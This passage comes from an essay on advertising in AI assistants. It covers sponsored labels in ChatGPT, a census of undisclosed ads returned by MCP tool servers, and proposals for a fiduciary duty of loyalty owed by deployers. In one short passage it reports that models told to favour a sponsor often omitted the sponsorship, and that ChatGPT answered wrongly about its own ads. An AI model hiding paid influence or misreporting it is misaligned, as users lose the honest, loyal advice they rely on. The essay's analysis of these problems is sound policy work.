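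Labels and layouts can also change after an audit. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (Search Engine Roundtable) reports that OpenAI replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved the label from the top left of the box to the right of each advertisement. The audit also came before OpenAI's test of business-sponsored agents, which talk to users who have clicked on an advertisement (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). Google already places some advertisements inside its AI Overviews as well as above and below them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

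### Labels that only a model reads

ChatGPT's own program draws the labeled box around an advertisement, so the user sees the label whatever the model writes. AI agents can also receive advertisements from outside tools, such as a flight-search service. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to send requests and receive results. If a tool returns a flight marked "Sponsored", the model reads that label as part of the text and can repeat it, reword it or leave it out of its reply.

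In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such advertisements across public MCP servers in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 listed their tools without requiring a login. They then sent test queries to tools that appeared safe to call and used language models to check the suspected advertisements. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that listed their tools. Of these, 495 mentioned advertising in their descriptions, 226 returned advertisements, and 142 did both.

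Advertising through these tools was therefore still rare, but the advertisements disclosed very little. The researchers checked 6,499 of them for five pieces of information, based on European and American rules.

| The advertisement | Share |
|---|---|
| Carries an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Explains why the tool selected it | 5.5% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
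| Is separate from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Does none of these | 42.2% |

The 9.3% is close to an older figure for human promoters. A 2018 study cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) found that about 10% of YouTube and Pinterest content with affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission, carried any disclosure. In both cases, individual operators often place the advertisements instead of a large advertising network with a standard label. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks for agents, but operators had inserted the advertisements themselves on about half of the servers that returned any.

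Repeating a question returned nearly the same advertisements, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers changed the topic or added an intention to buy. Within each tool, adding that intention didn't affect whether the advertisements carried a disclosure. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destinations, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own site, so an agent couldn't identify the seller without opening them.

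The census probably underestimates how much advertising there is. It left out 159,724 addresses that required a login, and it didn't call tools that could make changes, which would exclude any that complete a booking. It also couldn't confirm that anyone had been paid.

Nobody has yet measured how often agents pass sponsorship labels on to users. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often left out the sponsorship, but they had been instructed to favour the sponsor. An agent without such instructions might still drop the label when it condenses ten results into one sentence. Asking the model about advertising isn't a reliable substitute for a label. OpenAI said ChatGPT answered wrongly when a reporter asked it where its advertisements were, according to the title of AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

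Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard set of fields to each result, giving its sponsored status, the advertiser, the reason it was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's program would display these fields beside the result, whatever the model wrote. This would prevent dropped labels only if operators filled in the fields honestly, and they have a reason not to, since a "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to choose a product. A program could catch some omissions by looking for affiliate codes, which appeared in 42% of the links.

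Such tools also mean that one party earns the money and another gives the advice. If a flight-search tool collects the commission, the booking site could pass on a paid recommendation without earning anything or knowing that anyone had paid.

### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure rules let the deployer serve its own interests as long as it tells the user. Some scholars would instead treat the company behind an assistant as a fiduciary. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers, physicians and trustees, must put another person's interests first because that person depends on their judgement. Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI doesn't currently have this duty to its users.

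Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the more detailed account. A company has wide discretion over how its assistant behaves, and users come to rely on the assistant without being able to check how the company uses that discretion. This becomes a fiduciary relationship when the company undertakes to act for the user. It can do so through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests, even if the terms of service say otherwise.

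The four duties that follow are loyalty, care (which includes looking for harms that users can't see), candour about important facts, and good faith in changing the system. Under the duty of loyalty, a conflict of interest is itself a breach. A trustee who puts a trust's money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of the trustee's own interest.

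In the case of the booking assistant, a complainant would have to show that the deployer owed the user a duty of loyalty and let its interest in commissions shape the system. Contracts and training objectives could establish that commissions had shaped it. The deployer could be in breach even when the assistant recommended the cheap flight. The complainant would not need to prove that the leading question was manipulative, or work out which of two users with identical transcripts had bought the wrong headphones.

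A deployer must eliminate the conflict if it can. The booking site could charge every airline the same fixed fee per ticket, which would remove its reason to prefer either flight, though it would still have a reason to sell the user a flight. If the deployer can't eliminate the conflict, it must neutralise it by preventing it from influencing decisions that affect users. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant, holding independent reviews and recording why the company made each decision. If neutralising the conflict also fails, the deployer must stop the activity.

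Lange thinks engagement is especially hard to neutralise because it is often closely tied to what the company trains the system to maximise, whereas a financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice. The booking site's commissions are more like the adviser's, since the site can withhold information about them from every part of the system that chooses questions, flights or wording.

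This account is less clear about which assistants it covers and when loyalty forbids acting on commercial factors. Lange applies it to assistants that people use over long periods, so a general chatbot that someone has used for months would qualify, but a booking assistant used once might not. Erickson bases the duty on human-like design that invites users to treat a system as an adviser, which would cover the booking assistant more easily. Lange also says that loyalty forbids acting on commercial factors only where this "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". Read strictly, that condition would require showing that users lost something, which the account otherwise avoids.

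### Cost, paternalism and enforcement

The duty would cost deployers money, since they would lose some commissions and pay for reviews, and they might charge users who now get the service free. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint, yet they manage, and that the AI industry has ample resources. This is more convincing for OpenAI than for a small travel site. Lange proposes that outsiders check a company's claims about cost, which would help to distinguish a real burden from an excuse. A fixed fee would let even a small site keep earning from bookings.

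Critics may also worry about paternalism. An assistant with a duty to protect its users might refuse to recommend a vape, or talk a traveller out of an airline they simply like. Erickson would let it give information about legal but risky products, with a warning, and refuse only in egregious cases, though he concedes that the line is hard to draw. Lange acknowledges a related problem with the duty of care, which is that a company has to watch users more closely to detect harms they can't see themselves.

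A user's best interests may also be unclear. One traveller wants the lowest fare and another would pay $300 for a better departure time, and ideas of what is good for someone vary between cultures. This is a serious problem for a duty to achieve the best outcome, but much less of one for the rule against conflicts of interest, because a deployer can stop commissions from influencing a recommendation without knowing which flight is best. A deployer that wants to know more can ask the user a neutral question.

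The enforceability of a duty of loyalty is harder to defend. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. As Lange summarises their case, the platforms' business has a built-in conflict of interest, nobody could enforce the duty at that scale, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. A company that makes its money from advertising can't easily put users first in every decision, and no court could review millions of conversations the way it reviews one lawyer's treatment of one client.

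Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants on which users have come to rely, and by regulating how a company is organised rather than each answer its assistant gives. An inspector could then check, without reading any conversations, whether the team that trains the assistant has access to commission data. But most of these safeguards operate inside the company, so someone outside it would still need the power to inspect them and impose penalties. Lange also proposes the duty to supplement regulation and competition policy, not to replace them. A legislature could state in the law that a company which meets its duty of loyalty must still obey the rules on deception and unfair practices.
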